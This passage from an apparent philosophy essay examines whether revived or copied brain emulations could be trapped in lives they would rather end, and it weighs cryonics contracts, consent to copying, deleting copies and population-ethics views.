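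Caplan's readers argued about how to count suicides. One noted that the United States had 30,622 suicides in 2001, about one in 77 deaths, but around 400,000 emergency visits for self-inflicted injury. Another suggested that many suicides are bad judgements made on a very bad day, possibly while drunk. Perry answered that people like Caplan can't dismiss those deaths as irrational and also use the rarity of suicide to show how good life is. She is right, but by the same reasoning she can't treat each suicide as a considered judgement that life wasn't worth living. Most people who survive an attempt don't go on to die by suicide, so the wish to die is often temporary.

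Efforts to prevent suicide in poor farming regions raise the same problem. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated that a programme to ban certain pesticides would save 25,938 lives. *Sign of quality of life in GiveWell's analyses*, a post discussing this estimate, suggests that the people saved may find their lives not worth living. But if they had a lasting wish to die, many would presumably find another way, and the ban would save far fewer lives. Perry could reply that the ban only adds another obstacle. Researchers would have to ask the survivors years later to find out who is right.

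Suicide rates therefore can't be used to estimate how many lives are worse than non-existence, or even to set a minimum. They do make it unlikely that most people have a lasting wish to die strong enough to overcome the obstacles. An emulation's survival would be better evidence than a human's that life was worth living if the emulation could stop running painlessly whenever it liked and nobody had tampered with its fear of death. Its survival would not be evidence of this if it had no way to stop.

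### Hours that people would rather skip

People who are glad to be alive may still dislike much of their day. In *Suffering*, Metzinger (2016) describes a small pilot study with advanced philosophy students at the University of Mainz. For a week, each student received ten text messages a day at random times. After each message, they decided whether they would include the moment just before it in an afterlife made up only of repeated moments from their lives. They rejected 69% of the moments. In a second version, which asked only whether they would like to relive the moment in this life, they rejected just under 72%.

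Metzinger says that the data aren't significant and that philosophy students aren't a representative sample. The students also seem to have missed many of the messages. They accepted an average of 11.8 moments each, or 31%, which implies about 38 moments per student, but the server sent 70.

The students were surprised by their own answers and tried to explain them. Some said that most of their moments were neutral, others that only the best moments matter or that a life should be judged over longer periods. Metzinger suspects that such replies come from an unrealistically cheerful view of life, which he speculates evolved because creatures who noticed how unpleasant most moments were might stop having children. But the students have a point, because someone can decline to repeat a bus journey forever without wishing they had never taken it.

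*40% of the average life isn't worth living* (2022) describes another set of studies, which asked people whether they would skip to the end of whatever they were doing if the outcome would be the same. A person making tea, for example, would blink and find themselves drinking it. On average, people chose to skip 40% of their waking hours. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, as quoted by Fast Company Middle East, adds that bad experiences cancelled out nearly 60% of the good ones, and that the bad outweighed the good for more than a tenth of the participants. The participants were richer and better educated than average, and the results weren't representative of prisoners or homeless people.

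Whether someone would skip an experience matters more for emulations than for humans. A woman who would skip six hours of data entry still has her wages and her evening afterwards, but a copy of her that exists only for those six hours has neither. If the copy sees itself as a separate person, a survey finding that she is happy with her life as a whole is almost irrelevant to it.

### Slaves and forced labourers

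Evidence from enslaved people is mostly personal testimony. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland, wrote in his 1845 autobiography that he had often regretted his existence and wished himself dead, and that the hope of freedom kept him from killing himself. This is very close to saying that he preferred non-existence to life as a slave, but that the chance of freedom made his life as a whole worth continuing.

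Douglass's account can't represent the experiences of millions of slaves, and he was unusual in being able to publish it. In the 1930s, interviewers for a federal programme recorded the memories of more than 2,000 former slaves. Most had been children when slavery ended some 70 years before, and many were talking to white interviewers in the segregated South. The interviews also leave out everyone who died as a slave.

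Behaviour is an even poorer guide. Caplan points out that the penalty for quitting in Stalin's and Hitler's labour camps was death. A prisoner who kept working showed only that he preferred another day in the camp to being killed, perhaps because he hoped to get out. People in forced labour today are also hard to survey, because someone whose employer controls their movements and contacts can't answer a stranger's questions freely.

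### What carries over to emulations?

Emulations wouldn't have to suffer hunger or disease, which should make their poverty easier to bear than human poverty. Pain and discomfort, along with anxiety and depression, carried the most weight in the earlier English health values, and engineers could probably remove the pain. But health scores leave out much of what could go wrong. An emulation that felt no pain or anxiety and could do its job would score close to 1, the value of perfect health, even if it worked every waking hour and had lost everyone it knew.

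Alexander's *Survey Results* (2016) may be the closest anyone has come to asking people about a life of almost constant work. Alexander asked 1,090 people, mostly readers of his blog, whether they would rather die painlessly now or spend the rest of their lives as a fast-food cashier, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week, with time off only to eat, sleep and use the toilet. He told them to consider only their own interests. They were divided, with strong feelings on both sides. People who preferred a hard life to death in this and similar questions were also slightly more interested in cryonics, so people revived from cryonic preservation might tolerate endless work a little better than average.

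One reader would have taken the job because he could chat with customers and think his own thoughts. Another thought he might as well try it, since he could stop and be euthanised at any time. An emulation that checks accounts on a high dose of stimulants might have no customers to talk to, no spare attention and no way to stop.

An emulated worker might also have no family. Decerf and colleagues asked people whether they would give up half their income for a longer life, and why. Some who would said they wanted to be there for their children. Others refused because of what losing the income would do to their families. A person revived after a century could have neither reason. If people often find poverty worth enduring for the sake of others, we can't assume that a solitary worker would too.

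An emulation's hardship could also last longer than the hardship in these surveys. Time trade-off questions cover ten years in a bad state, and the longest life offered in Decerf and colleagues' survey was 60 more years. People who accept these terms know that the hardship will end. An emulation running a hundred times faster than a human brain would live through 60 years in about seven months, and its owner could keep it running long after that.

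## Could someone be revived into a life they would rather end but cannot?

Yes, this could happen to someone revived as an emulation, because an emulation can stop running only if whoever controls the hardware allows it. Someone who hated life as software might be unable to end it, possibly for far longer than a human lifetime. People who sign up for cryonics therefore have something to lose, contrary to a popular argument. Signing up could still be reasonable, since a good revival might be much more likely than a bad one.

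### The argument that there is nothing to lose

Robert Ettinger, who taught physics, made the case for cryonics in his 1964 book *The Prospect of Immortality*. He wrote that "the freezer is more attractive than the grave", even for people who doubt what science will achieve. People who are frozen will stay dead if scientists never learn to revive them, as they would have in a grave, but they will get centuries of extra life if scientists succeed. In *Cryonics* (2024), the philosopher Daniel Story calls this the standard argument for cryonics and notes that major cryonics organisations still promote Ettinger's book.

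Shaw's *Cryoethics* (2009) presents paying for cryonics as an improved version of Pascal's Wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because they gain everything if they are right and lose nothing if they are wrong. Shaw replaces heaven with revival, hell with oblivion, and a life of religious observance with a fee of $80,000. A customer who is never revived has lost some money but will not exist to regret it, while one who is revived might live forever.

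In game theory, one option weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. The standard argument covers only the first two rows of this table.

| What happens | Someone who signs up | Someone who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever revives them | Stays dead | Stays dead |
| They would return to a good life | Does better than staying dead | Stays dead |
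| They would return to a terrible life they can't end | Does worse than staying dead | Stays dead |

If those two rows were the only possibilities, signing up would weakly dominate not signing up, apart from the fee. Biostasis' *Cryonics Revival Scenarios* describes a similar wager by the cryonics advocate Ralph Merkle as a four-cell grid of whether people sign up and whether cryonics works. But cryonics could "work" for someone who wakes up in misery, and the grid has no separate cell for that outcome.

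### Trap situations

Story says that a person is in a trap situation if their life will never again be worth living and they cannot end it. Some people are already in one, such as prisoners being slowly tortured to death and many patients with late-stage Alzheimer's or untreatable depression. Someone who faces ten terrible years followed by a happy century is not in a trap situation, and neither is someone whose life is hopeless but who could end it tomorrow.

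Story sets aside some bad outcomes. We might be living in a computer simulation whose makers plan to punish cryonics customers with billions of years of agony, but nobody needs to consider this because there is no evidence for it. A botched revival that causes a few minutes of pain and confusion before permanent death is about as bad as no revival. Story thinks other cases are realistic enough to matter. Future humans or a superintelligent AI might keep a revived person alive for agonising experiments, because people from the past would be rare and studying them could reveal a lot.

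In Story's other main example, a technology company runs an uploaded person in a virtual world at 10,000 times normal speed. The person finds life there unbearably tedious and wants to stop, but the company makes money from its digital residents and won't let them end their lives. It keeps the world running for 50 calendar years, which the resident experiences as 500,000 years.

Story's earlier essay *Cryonics* (2022) describes a slower version, with 50,000 years of depression, and some traps that don't involve a greedy company. In one, preservation damages a woman's brain, and advanced medicine then keeps her alive for centuries with severe dementia. In another, a revived person can't adjust to a strange new society that forbids suicide and can enforce the ban.

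The claim of weak dominance is that signing up never turns out worse, so one realistic case like this refutes it, whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million. Story compares this to a common objection to Pascal, that believing in God for selfish reasons might send you to hell. Shaw also considered a possible loss, but only a religious one, in which God shuts customers out of heaven for trying to escape death. *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia* (Minerva and Sandberg, 2017), which is sympathetic to cryonics, concedes the main point in passing when it assumes that having experiences is better than having none, unless they contain mostly or only suffering.

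Few worthwhile things are free of risk, though. Most people would drive to a friend's wedding even though a crash could leave them paralysed. Story accepts that cryonics may also be a risk worth taking, but advocates would have to argue that traps are unlikely. They could no longer dismiss doubts about whether revival will work by saying that failure would leave people no worse off.

### How the length of a trap changes the bet

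If staying dead counts as zero and we ignore the fee, preservation is worthwhile only if

p × G > q × B

Here p is the chance of a good revival, G is how good it would be, q is the chance of a trap, and B is how bad it would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer has a 5% chance of 100 good years, each worth +1, and a 0.1% chance of a trap, where each year is worth −1. The chance of a good revival is then worth 0.05 × 100 = 5.

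| Length of the trap as the person experiences it | Calendar time at 10,000 times normal speed | Expected loss from the trap | Value of the whole bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 44 hours | 0.05 | +4.95 |
| 5,000 years | 6 months | 5 | 0 |
| 50,000 years | 5 years | 50 | −45 |
| 500,000 years | 50 years | 500 | −495 |

The probabilities are the same in every row, with a good revival fifty times as likely as a trap. The bet goes from very good to terrible only because the trap gets longer.

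An advocate could reply that good lives might be just as long. If the good revival also lasted 500,000 years, it would add 25,000 to the bet's expected value, far more than the 500 that the trap subtracts. Shaw makes roughly this point in calling the potential benefits "virtually infinite". Traps therefore outweigh good revivals only if they tend to last longer, or if people care less about extra good years than about extra bad ones. Both are plausible, because someone with a good life can end it when they have had enough, and many people would give up a small chance of living for 500,000 years to avoid an even smaller chance of suffering for that long.

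Being able to leave reduces the expected loss more than most changes in the odds do. In the worst row, making the trap ten times less likely reduces the expected loss from 500 to 50, while letting the person leave after one bad year reduces it from 500 to 0.001.

Nobody knows the real value of q. McKenzie and colleagues asked practitioners what was most likely to go wrong with preservation today, and the main answers were poor preservation even under ideal conditions, patients living too far away, and badly performed procedures. These failures would mostly leave a patient dead. Practitioners understandably concentrate on problems they can fix, so the survey provides little evidence about traps.

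### Would a company trap its workers for profit?

Story's company, however greedy, would keep a miserable resident working only if the resident's labour paid for the hardware, the company could stop the resident from leaving or refusing to work, and the misery neither reduced output nor was cheap to remove.

Running a mind 10,000 times faster takes at least 10,000 times as much computing per calendar year. If a year at human speed costs $1,000, as in the earlier examples, one resident would cost $10 million per calendar year and $500 million over the 50 years. A worker with Hanson's typical 10% margin would earn the company $50 million in profit. But the revived office worker from the earlier example, who earns $450 less than the running cost for each year at human speed once copies of specialists are plentiful, would lose the company $225 million.

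The 500,000 years may also be too long for a single mind. If emulations eventually go crazy or stop learning, as Hanson guesses, the company might restart each worker from an early backup every 1,000 years. This would split the 500,000 years into 500 runs, and nobody would remember all of them. The total tedium would be the same, but whether one person or 500 suffered it depends on whether a restarted copy is the same person.

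It would be easier to stop an emulated mind from ending its life than to stop it from refusing to work, since software can't switch off its own computer unless somebody gives it that power. If a miserable emulation went on strike, a company that cared only about profit would have no reason to keep paying for the hardware unless it could frighten the emulation back to work or restore an earlier version that hadn't yet given up.

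The company also needs a reason not to relieve the misery. Suppose it costs $1 million to adjust a resident's mood so that they enjoy the work. Over 500,000 years of experience, that is $2 a year. If the resident's output sells for $1,100 a year, the change pays for itself if boredom was reducing output by more than about 0.2%. Boredom probably reduces output by at least that much in any work that needs attention, so a profitable trap is more likely to involve anxiety than boredom. If misery has no effect on output, the company has no financial reason to spend even $2. If anxious workers produce more, the company would have a financial reason to keep them anxious even if relief were free.

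These conditions are most likely to all hold in the early years, while wages are still high and engineers might not yet be good at controlling moods. But early emulations would probably run slowly, so a few years trapped would feel like a few years or less. By the time hardware could run a mind thousands of times faster, most revived people would probably be unprofitable to run, except those with rare skills.

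A company could also profit from residents as customers. If a revived person's trust fund pays the company a fixed fee for each calendar year, letting that person leave would end the income. But this company would save money by running people slowly. At a tenth of human speed, 50 calendar years would feel like five, a much shorter trap than Story's.

So labour is probably not the main reason to fear being trapped in such a life. A researcher who wants to study someone, a sadist, or a government that bans suicide doesn't need the person to earn anything. They would still have to pay for the computing, and most would have little reason to buy enough for 500,000 years.

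### Could people leave, or rely on kind revivers?

Advocates usually answer worries about a bad future by saying that revived people could kill themselves. Ettinger wrote that anyone who disliked the future could do so or "climb back into the freezer", and Shaw says that even immortals could commit suicide if they got bored. This answers some fears about loneliness and culture shock, but by definition a person in a trap situation can't end it. Like Perry, Story notes that suicide isn't always easy. A deeply miserable person might be unwilling to do it, and cryonics would then have made them worse off even without a trap.

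An emulation that wanted to end its life could ask someone to pause it. That would be painless and would leave open the chance of a better future. But the file would still exist, and its next owner could start it again.

Another reply is that a society advanced enough to revive people would also be too decent to trap them. Story says this might be true, but nobody can know. A reader commenting on *Cryonics companies should let people make conditions for reawakening* doubted that societies reliably become kinder, and asked whether twelve strokes of a cane are harsher than a long prison sentence with 30,000 hours of unpaid labour. Cryonics organisations would insist that they'd never revive anyone into a trap, but Story thinks it very unlikely that anyone now working in cryonics will live to see revival technology.

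Decent people could also trap someone in a life they want to end. A virtual world might ban suicide because most suicidal residents soon change their minds. That rule could be good for people who grew up there but disastrous for someone from the 21st century who never adapts. Revivers might also fail to recognise real misery. Merkle (2018), in *Revival of Alcor Patients*, imagines asking a revived patient how they feel and hearing "Terrible! I don't feel like myself!" Merkle points out that the restoration might still be accurate, because some people say such things anyway.

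The best reason for optimism is that reviving someone takes effort, and relatives or people keeping an old promise are more likely to make that effort than torturers are. This lowers q, but not to zero.

Even a small q matters if governments preserve many people. In *Cryonics for all?*, the philosopher Tena Thau (2020) argues that governments should promote cryonics, and asks whether they should encourage, subsidise or even require it. Thau considers objections about autonomy, cost and population, but says the most serious is that revivers might inflict suffering. If a government preserved a million people and each had a 0.1% chance of ending up in a trap, it should expect about 1,000 to be trapped. Adults can take that risk for themselves, but imposing it on people who would have refused is much harder to justify.

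### Preferences that revival would change

Story's other objection applies even if nobody is stuck in a life they would rather end. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you what something is like, which you couldn't have known beforehand, and also changes what you care about. Having a first child is the usual example. You don't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for you, and your present wish to travel the world may not matter much to you once you're a parent.

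Someone living in 400 BCE couldn't have judged whether life in the United States today would be good for them, even if it would have been. They wouldn't have known enough about it, and living there would have changed the standards they used to judge it. Story expects revival in the distant future to be similar, so the standard argument can't rest on the assumption that a successful revival is a benefit. Customers can't confidently assign a value to G, though Story doesn't predict that revived people will be unhappy.

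The objection is weaker for the worst outcomes. The person from 400 BCE couldn't have judged life in modern Chicago, but would have known that centuries of torture is bad. Customers may therefore know more about what they could lose than what they could gain. Boredom is harder to judge in advance, because someone who dreads the virtual world now might come to love it.

Story allows that people can rationally choose revival to find out what the future is like and who they would become in it. Studies of cryonics customers suggest this motive is common. Curiosity gives a person a reason to sign up without knowing G, but it does not reduce the risk of being trapped in a life they would rather end.

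Advance instructions are also risky because preferences can change. A customer might write, "End my life if I am ever doing clerical work around the clock." But the person who wakes up might come to like the work, as Elena did, so it would be safer to let them decide.

### What a secure exit would need

Bostrom suggests an "escape hatch" into death, for use if life becomes permanently worse than annihilation. He also sees great value in making it possible for somebody to intervene if an economy of emulations goes badly wrong.

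An emulated person who can stop their own program could still be revived from a backup. If the owner kept yesterday's copy, the person could end their life this morning and be restarted this afternoon with no memory of having done so. A right to end one's life therefore has to cover saved copies as well as the running program. It also has to protect the wish to die, because an owner who can delete that wish can keep the person running without refusing a request to stop.

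Most people would want a waiting period before an emulation could end its life, so that nobody dies because of one bad evening, but the wait would have to be measured in the emulation's own time. At 10,000 times normal speed, 30 calendar days would feel like more than 800 years. A wait that felt like 30 days would take about four minutes, which is too short for a human official to review the request, so an AI or another emulation running at the same speed would have to do it. The reviewer should be independent of the owner, who might otherwise bully unprofitable workers into asking to die.

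### What preservation organisations promise now

Merkle describes three ways to revive the patients of Alcor, a cryonics nonprofit in Arizona. Tiny robots could repair the frozen tissue, a machine could scan it and build a restored body from the data, or the scan could become an emulation. Members who want to come back as emulations would have to tell Alcor before they go into storage, and Merkle suggests that Alcor provide forms for this. Biostasis says that Alcor already lets members state preferences about revival, but questions whether anyone can yet give informed consent to methods other than repairing the original tissue. The nonprofit Carboncopies is developing an ethics framework for brain emulation that includes informed consent.

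Alcor's standard form for members' choices, the *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement Addendum*, covers whether to preserve the whole body or only the head and what happens to leftover money, among other things. It has no questions about how members want to return, whether anyone may emulate them, or whether they want a guaranteed way to end their lives afterwards.

Writing these wishes down elsewhere would not bind Alcor to much. Under its *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership*, Alcor will try in good faith to follow members' choices but keeps "sole and absolute discretion". It can change the agreement with 30 days' notice or assign it to someone else. If it can no longer look after its patients, it can pass them to another organisation, whose good faith it doesn't guarantee. The agreement is not a trust, and Alcor has no fiduciary duty (a legal duty to put the member's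 interests first). Alcor also says it can't determine how future laws will control revival. It is at least being honest about these limits, since no organisation could truthfully guarantee what strangers will do in a century.

The start-up Nectome, which plans to preserve terminally ill people after a medically assisted death, asks more relevant questions. According to Nectome's *Less Dead*, clients can choose whether the company should cremate them if it is about to lose custody of their bodies, or do its best to keep them preserved under someone else's control. They can also restrict uploading that destroys the brain, for example by asking Nectome to wait 100 years and then use it only if there is no alternative, or to wait until 1,000 other people have tried it and liked it.

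Waiting until 1,000 customers say they are satisfied is a clever response to the problem of transformative experience, because those customers would know what the experience is like. But their approval would be weak evidence if someone had edited their moods or deleted those who complained.

Refusing emulation altogether would protect against the longest traps, since a biological brain can't run at 10,000 times normal speed and would experience fifty calendar years as fifty years. The refusal would have to cover scan data too, because Merkle's method of building a restored body leaves a file that someone could run. Refusing emulation might also reduce the chance of any revival. According to the Cryonics Society, traditional cryonicists think that chemical fixation, which Nectome uses, gives up the possibility of direct biological revival, though the practitioners McKenzie and colleagues surveyed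 were more hopeful about molecular repair.

### Which safeguards would last?

| Safeguard | If the owner or custodian changes | If the law turns hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes in a company's files | The new custodian can ignore them | They offer no protection |
| A contract about revival | It helps only if the new custodian takes on its duties and someone can sue | Lawmakers can override it |
| An independent trust that pays for hardware and checks on the person | It can survive, because the trustee doesn't work for the custodian | Lawmakers could take its money or deny that the person has any rights |
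| A legal right to exit | It survives, because it binds every owner | Lawmakers can repeal it, or an owner can move the file abroad |
| An exit built into the software | It fails if the owner can alter the program or run an older copy | It can still work if the owner can't remove it |
| Cremation before custody changes | It survives if someone carries it out in time | It survives if someone carries it out in time |

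A legal exit right and an independent trustee who can check on the person and go to court would together protect against most changes of owner. Neither would be reliable if the law became hostile. Under Ohio's bill, for example, the company running the emulation could end up owning the trust's money. According to epocrates' *1 in 4 doctors say brain preservation after death could work* (2026), several hundred people are already in storage. They can no longer add instructions or appoint a trustee.

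Only cremation would certainly remain effective after both kinds of change, but it also rules out a good revival. Whether it is worth choosing depends mostly on how long traps would last. In the earlier bet, suppose that a fifth of the good revivals but nine tenths of the traps would happen after Nectome lost custody. Cremation would then give up 1 of the 5 units of expected good, and would prevent an expected loss of 0.0009 for each year the trap lasted. Cremation would therefore be the better choice for a client who expects traps to last longer than about 1,100 years. An emulation running at 10,000 times normal speed would live through that many years in about six weeks.

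## Does the original's consent justify creating poor or short-lived copies?

The original's consent isn't enough by itself, because an emulation that agrees to be copied risks the future of a mind that doesn't exist yet, whereas someone who signs up for cryonics risks their own. Whether the copy would be glad to exist and could refuse the work matters more than the original's consent. Even if every copy is glad to exist, philosophers disagree about whether a huge number of poor copies is better than a small number of rich ones.

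### Hanson's defence

Each new copy competes for work, so families that copy themselves heavily end up with less wealth per member. Hanson doesn't think this is bad from their point of view. He says their choice shows that they "prefer many poorer copies to a single richer copy", just as parents prefer the expense of children to a life of leisure. The copies would mostly value their lives too, since falling wages favour people who value life even when it is hard.

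Comparing emulations to parents makes the choice to copy look freer than it is. A couple who decide against having children keep their money, but an emulation that refuses to copy itself still loses its wage once others agree to be copied, and then needs savings to live on. Its decision to make copies shows what it prefers when wages are falling, but it might still wish that nobody could be copied.

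In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson argued that universal abundance is possible only with strict limits on population. He described this as abundance for people who already exist and the worst possible poverty for those who don't yet. That description is misleading, because a copy that nobody makes isn't poor. A limit on copying may still prevent many good lives, which may be a reason to oppose it.

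Hanson makes a more careful plea in his post *On Disowning Descendants*, which *Superintelligence 18* quotes at length. He imagines parents who want to disown a child for refusing to fight in a war or for working for a cigarette company. He says they should first ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of their core values, or just an opinion they adopted in support of something deeper. Foragers despised farming life, and farmers despised industrial life, but we would advise both to look closely at their descendants before rejecting them. For the same reason, he asks us to study emulations' lives from the inside and to listen to their criticisms of ours. If people still reject that way of life afterward, he can't confidently tell them they are wrong.

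This is good advice for anyone who recoils from virtual bodies or from living among copies of themselves, but it is less useful for judging consent. The typical resident descends from people who agreed to copying and were content with the result. A copy that hates its life is unusual and may last only an afternoon, so we learn little about it from the typical resident, just as we would learn little about slaves by asking typical citizens of a slave-owning society about their own lives.

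### An original who doesn't care

The lawyer in Hanson's example agreed to a copy only if she thought it would find its life worth living. But nothing forces an original to consider this before consenting. One reader of *Superintelligence 18* thought there are already many egoists who would sign almost anything for their copies.

Suppose a company offers Marcus, an emulated accountant, $10,000 for permission to make one copy of him. The copy will work sixteen hours a day for ten years, while Marcus keeps his home and his job. The money is worth +1 to him, but he would rate the copy's ten years at −20 if he had to live through them himself.

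| How Marcus thinks of the copy | His calculation | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger whose life doesn't concern him | +1 | Yes |
| Someone he has an even chance of waking up as | (1 − 20) / 2 = −9.5 | No |
| Someone whose life matters as much as his own | 1 − 20 = −19 | No |

Marcus is an egoist and believes the copy will be somebody else, so he signs. When the copy complains, the company can reply that he remembers signing. But he remembers agreeing that somebody else would do the work, and the consent is defective whether or not Marcus's belief was right. If the copy is somebody else, Marcus had no more authority to sign for him than for a neighbour, and if the copy is Marcus, he misunderstood what he was signing.

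Another reader had less sympathy for copies who suffer at the hands of other copies. The reader argued that anyone who complains of being oppressed by a nearly identical copy all but admits that they would oppress others if they could. Marcus's copy would certainly have signed, since he remembers doing it. That may weaken his right to blame Marcus, but it doesn't make the ten years any better, and it doesn't excuse the company, just as a pickpocket's habits don't excuse someone who steals from him.

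The company could get more meaningful consent by tossing a coin after the copying to decide whether the original or the copy goes home. Marcus would then have a selfish reason to care about the job. If the company wanted a million copies and drew lots, he would have about a one in a million chance of going home, so he would in effect be deciding whether to take the job himself.

Consent is weaker still when a copy comes from an old backup. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, an AI person who promises in July to give some lectures, dies in August and is restored from a backup made in March. The restored Shriya doesn't remember the promise and dreads giving the lectures. Schwitzgebel thinks that perhaps she should keep the promise, but maybe not if the backup were five years old. The same problem arises if a 60-year-old emulation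 sells copies of her 50-year-old self, since none of those copies agreed to the sale. Employers who want workers at their peak would often prefer the earlier backup.

Consent also protects workers less when employers can copy them. An employer who needs a million human workers for a horrible job has to find a million willing people, and will probably have to improve the job. An employer using emulations needs only one willing worker to copy. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, give this as a reason why informed consent can't reliably protect digital minds, even ones as capable as a human adult. If there is demand for compliant workers, copying can turn one unusually compliant individual into "an enormous exploited underclass".

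### Parents, and people who sell themselves

Few people think it is wrong to have children just because children can't consent to being born. Copying has some advantages over parenthood. An original knows the copy's tastes, fears and abilities in detail, while parents know little about who their child will be. The copy also starts life as an adult, without years of dependence on people it didn't choose.

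But parents have to look after their child or hand it over to someone who will, and they can't borrow the cost of the birth and make the baby repay it. Hanson's copies, by contrast, may start life owing the price of their own brains and bodies. Most parents also love their children, whereas a lender needn't feel anything for a copy. Bostrom and Shulman say that governments must regulate the creation of digital minds, partly because firms and states may lack parental instincts.

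Selling oneself into servitude may be a closer comparison. Courts in most countries won't enforce such a contract, even if the seller fully understood it. But that seller at least does the work himself. Marcus's case is more like selling a twin brother, because he keeps the money while a copy does the ten years of labour.

The obvious remedy is to ask the copy for its own consent as soon as it wakes up. Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should put a digital mind to work without its informed consent if it can give it. Refusing has to be a real option, so somebody must pay to run the copies that refuse. Suppose 5% refuse, and their creator must run each one for ten years at $1,000 a year. That adds about $526 to the cost of each copy that accepts, or $53 for every year of a ten-year career. With wages of $1,100 a year, an employer who didn't seek consent could charge about 5% less, so the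 rule would need legal enforcement.

Trying one copy first would risk less harm than making many at once. If that copy does the job for a month and then says it wishes it had never woken up, the next million would probably say the same. The original could hear this before agreeing to any more. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a similar safeguard for changes to a mind, in which an earlier saved version observes the effects and approves or vetoes them.

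They also propose two standards for minds that can judge their own creation. Creators should design and treat such minds so that they will probably approve of having been created. Creators should also try to avoid making a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve. The second standard guards against engineers who design minds to approve regardless of how they fare, but it would also rule out a copy that sincerely prefers a miserable life to none. That seems acceptable, because not creating such a copy leaves nobody worse off, and it is very hard to tell sincere approval from the engineered kind.

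### Is deleting a copy like forgetting a party?

Much of the economic appeal of emulation comes from the short-lived copies that Hanson expects to be common. According to *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, many of the productivity gains come from copying and deleting emulations freely, without objections from those deleted. For example, an employer could save a worker's state at regular intervals, find the moment when the worker was most productive, and keep restarting from there.

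Suppose a translator copies herself at noon. The copy translates a manual, and someone deletes the copy at five o'clock. Hanson likens this kind of ending to forgetting a drunken party. The translator still has her husband, her garden and all her memories up to noon, so only the copy's afternoon is lost.

The comparison works if you think a person is mainly their memories and character. The woman who wakes up with a hangover still has the memories and character she had before the party, just as the translator at five o'clock still has those she had at noon. But the hungover woman was at the party herself, while the translator spent the afternoon elsewhere as her copy worked on the manual. If you think survival requires an unbroken stream of experience, the copy doesn't survive the afternoon, even though the drinker survives the night.

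Bostrom describes the practice much more darkly in *Superintelligence*, under the heading "Voluntary slavery, casual death". According to the summary in *Superintelligence 18*, he thinks switching off a copy is "in a sense killing a person".

Schwitzgebel suggests that death could become a matter of degree. If Shriya loses five months, her friends have something to mourn, though the loss may be closer to amnesia than to death. If her only backup was made when she was five, the loss is much more like death. On this view, Hanson's comparison is fairly good for a copy that lasts an afternoon but poor for one that spends ten years on a project before its employer deletes it.

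How bad the deletion is also depends on what the copy wants at five o'clock. She may not mind, because everything she cares about will carry on without her. Deletion then frustrates few of her desires, provided nobody tampered with her fear of death. But she may have had an idea for a novel that afternoon and want to write it, or she may be afraid. In that case her agreement at noon shouldn't bind her, just as a signed form doesn't bind a patient who changes her mind on the way to the operating theatre. An afternoon is also too short to tell a lasting wish from a passing one. If there is any doubt, it would be better to pause her than to delete her, because a pause is reversible.

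Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain that short-lived copies could have strong claims to a longer life because they would be mature adults who had existed for hours and could go on for centuries, but would soon end unless somebody subsidised them. They could be entitled to resources or other compensation if dying young is a great loss when you could have lived long, or unfair when others do live long. If death is also bad in itself, fast turnover makes things worse, because a machine running one-hour copies has 8,766 deaths a year, compared with one death in fifty years if it runs a single person for that long.

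Keeping every copy running would be prohibitively expensive. An employer that makes a thousand one-hour copies a day needs about 42 machines, which cost $42,000 a year if each costs $1,000 a year. If none of the copies ended, there would be 365,000 after a year, and running them would cost $365 million a year. Storing paused copies would be far cheaper. One reader of *Superintelligence 18* guessed that people would come to see an important difference between "he's dead" and "he's not running". If nobody ever restarts a copy, the only difference is that someone still could. Another reader proposed merging a copy's memories into a similar copy instead of deleting them, but wasn't sure this is feasible.

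### A thousand rich emulations or a million poor ones?

Suppose all the copies are glad to exist, but barely. Philosophers have several ways of deciding whether adding such lives makes the world better. The total view adds up everyone's welfare. The average view divides that total by the number of people. A critical-level view counts an added life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some positive level, which is one way to capture Broome's doubts about lives barely better than an empty one. A strict person-affecting view counts only what happens to people who already exist.

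The table compares a thousand emulations at +90 with a million at +1, using a critical level of 5. For the person-affecting view, it assumes that the thousand already exist and would fall to +1 if 999,000 others joined them.

| View | A thousand at +90 | A million at +1 | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 90,000 | 1,000,000 | The million |
| Average | 90 | 1 | The thousand |
| Critical level of 5 | 1,000 × 85 = 85,000 | 1,000,000 × (−4) = −4,000,000 | The thousand |
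| Strict person-affecting | No change | 1,000 × (−89) = −89,000 | The thousand |

Only the total view favours the million, and it leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. *The weight of suffering* (Mogensen, 2022) quotes this as the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there must be some much larger population that would be better, even though its members' lives are "barely worth living". In the example, 90,001 emulations at +1 would be enough to beat the thousand at +90.

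The Repugnant Conclusion is an objection to Hanson's future only if his poor emulations have lives barely worth living, and a subsistence wage doesn't imply that. If they are cheerful and absorbed in their work, they might be at +50 rather than near zero, and a million of them would be far from repugnant.

The other views also have problems. On the average view, whether you should make a copy depends on how happy everyone else is, including the dead. Parfit objected, as quoted by Mogensen, that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children". On the critical-level view, adding a thousand emulations at +1 makes the world worse by 4,000, although all of them are glad to exist. Adding a hundred at −10 makes it worse by only 1,500, so by this measure it is better to create a hundred miserable lives than a thousand slightly good ones.

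The strict person-affecting view has a worse problem. If the thousand existing emulations owned the hardware, copying might raise them from +90 to +95, and it would then count as an improvement on this view however wretched the copies were. Shulman and Bostrom note that the view also implies we have no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. They describe an asymmetric version that avoids the problem with wretched copies, since it gives us strong reasons not to create bad lives but no reason to create good ones.

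None of these calculations includes the original's consent. On the total view, a happy copy improves the world even if the original objected to making it. On the asymmetric view, creating a miserable copy is wrong, and the original's consent doesn't change that. Consent may still matter for other reasons, such as respect for the original's control over their own mind.

### If some of the million are below zero

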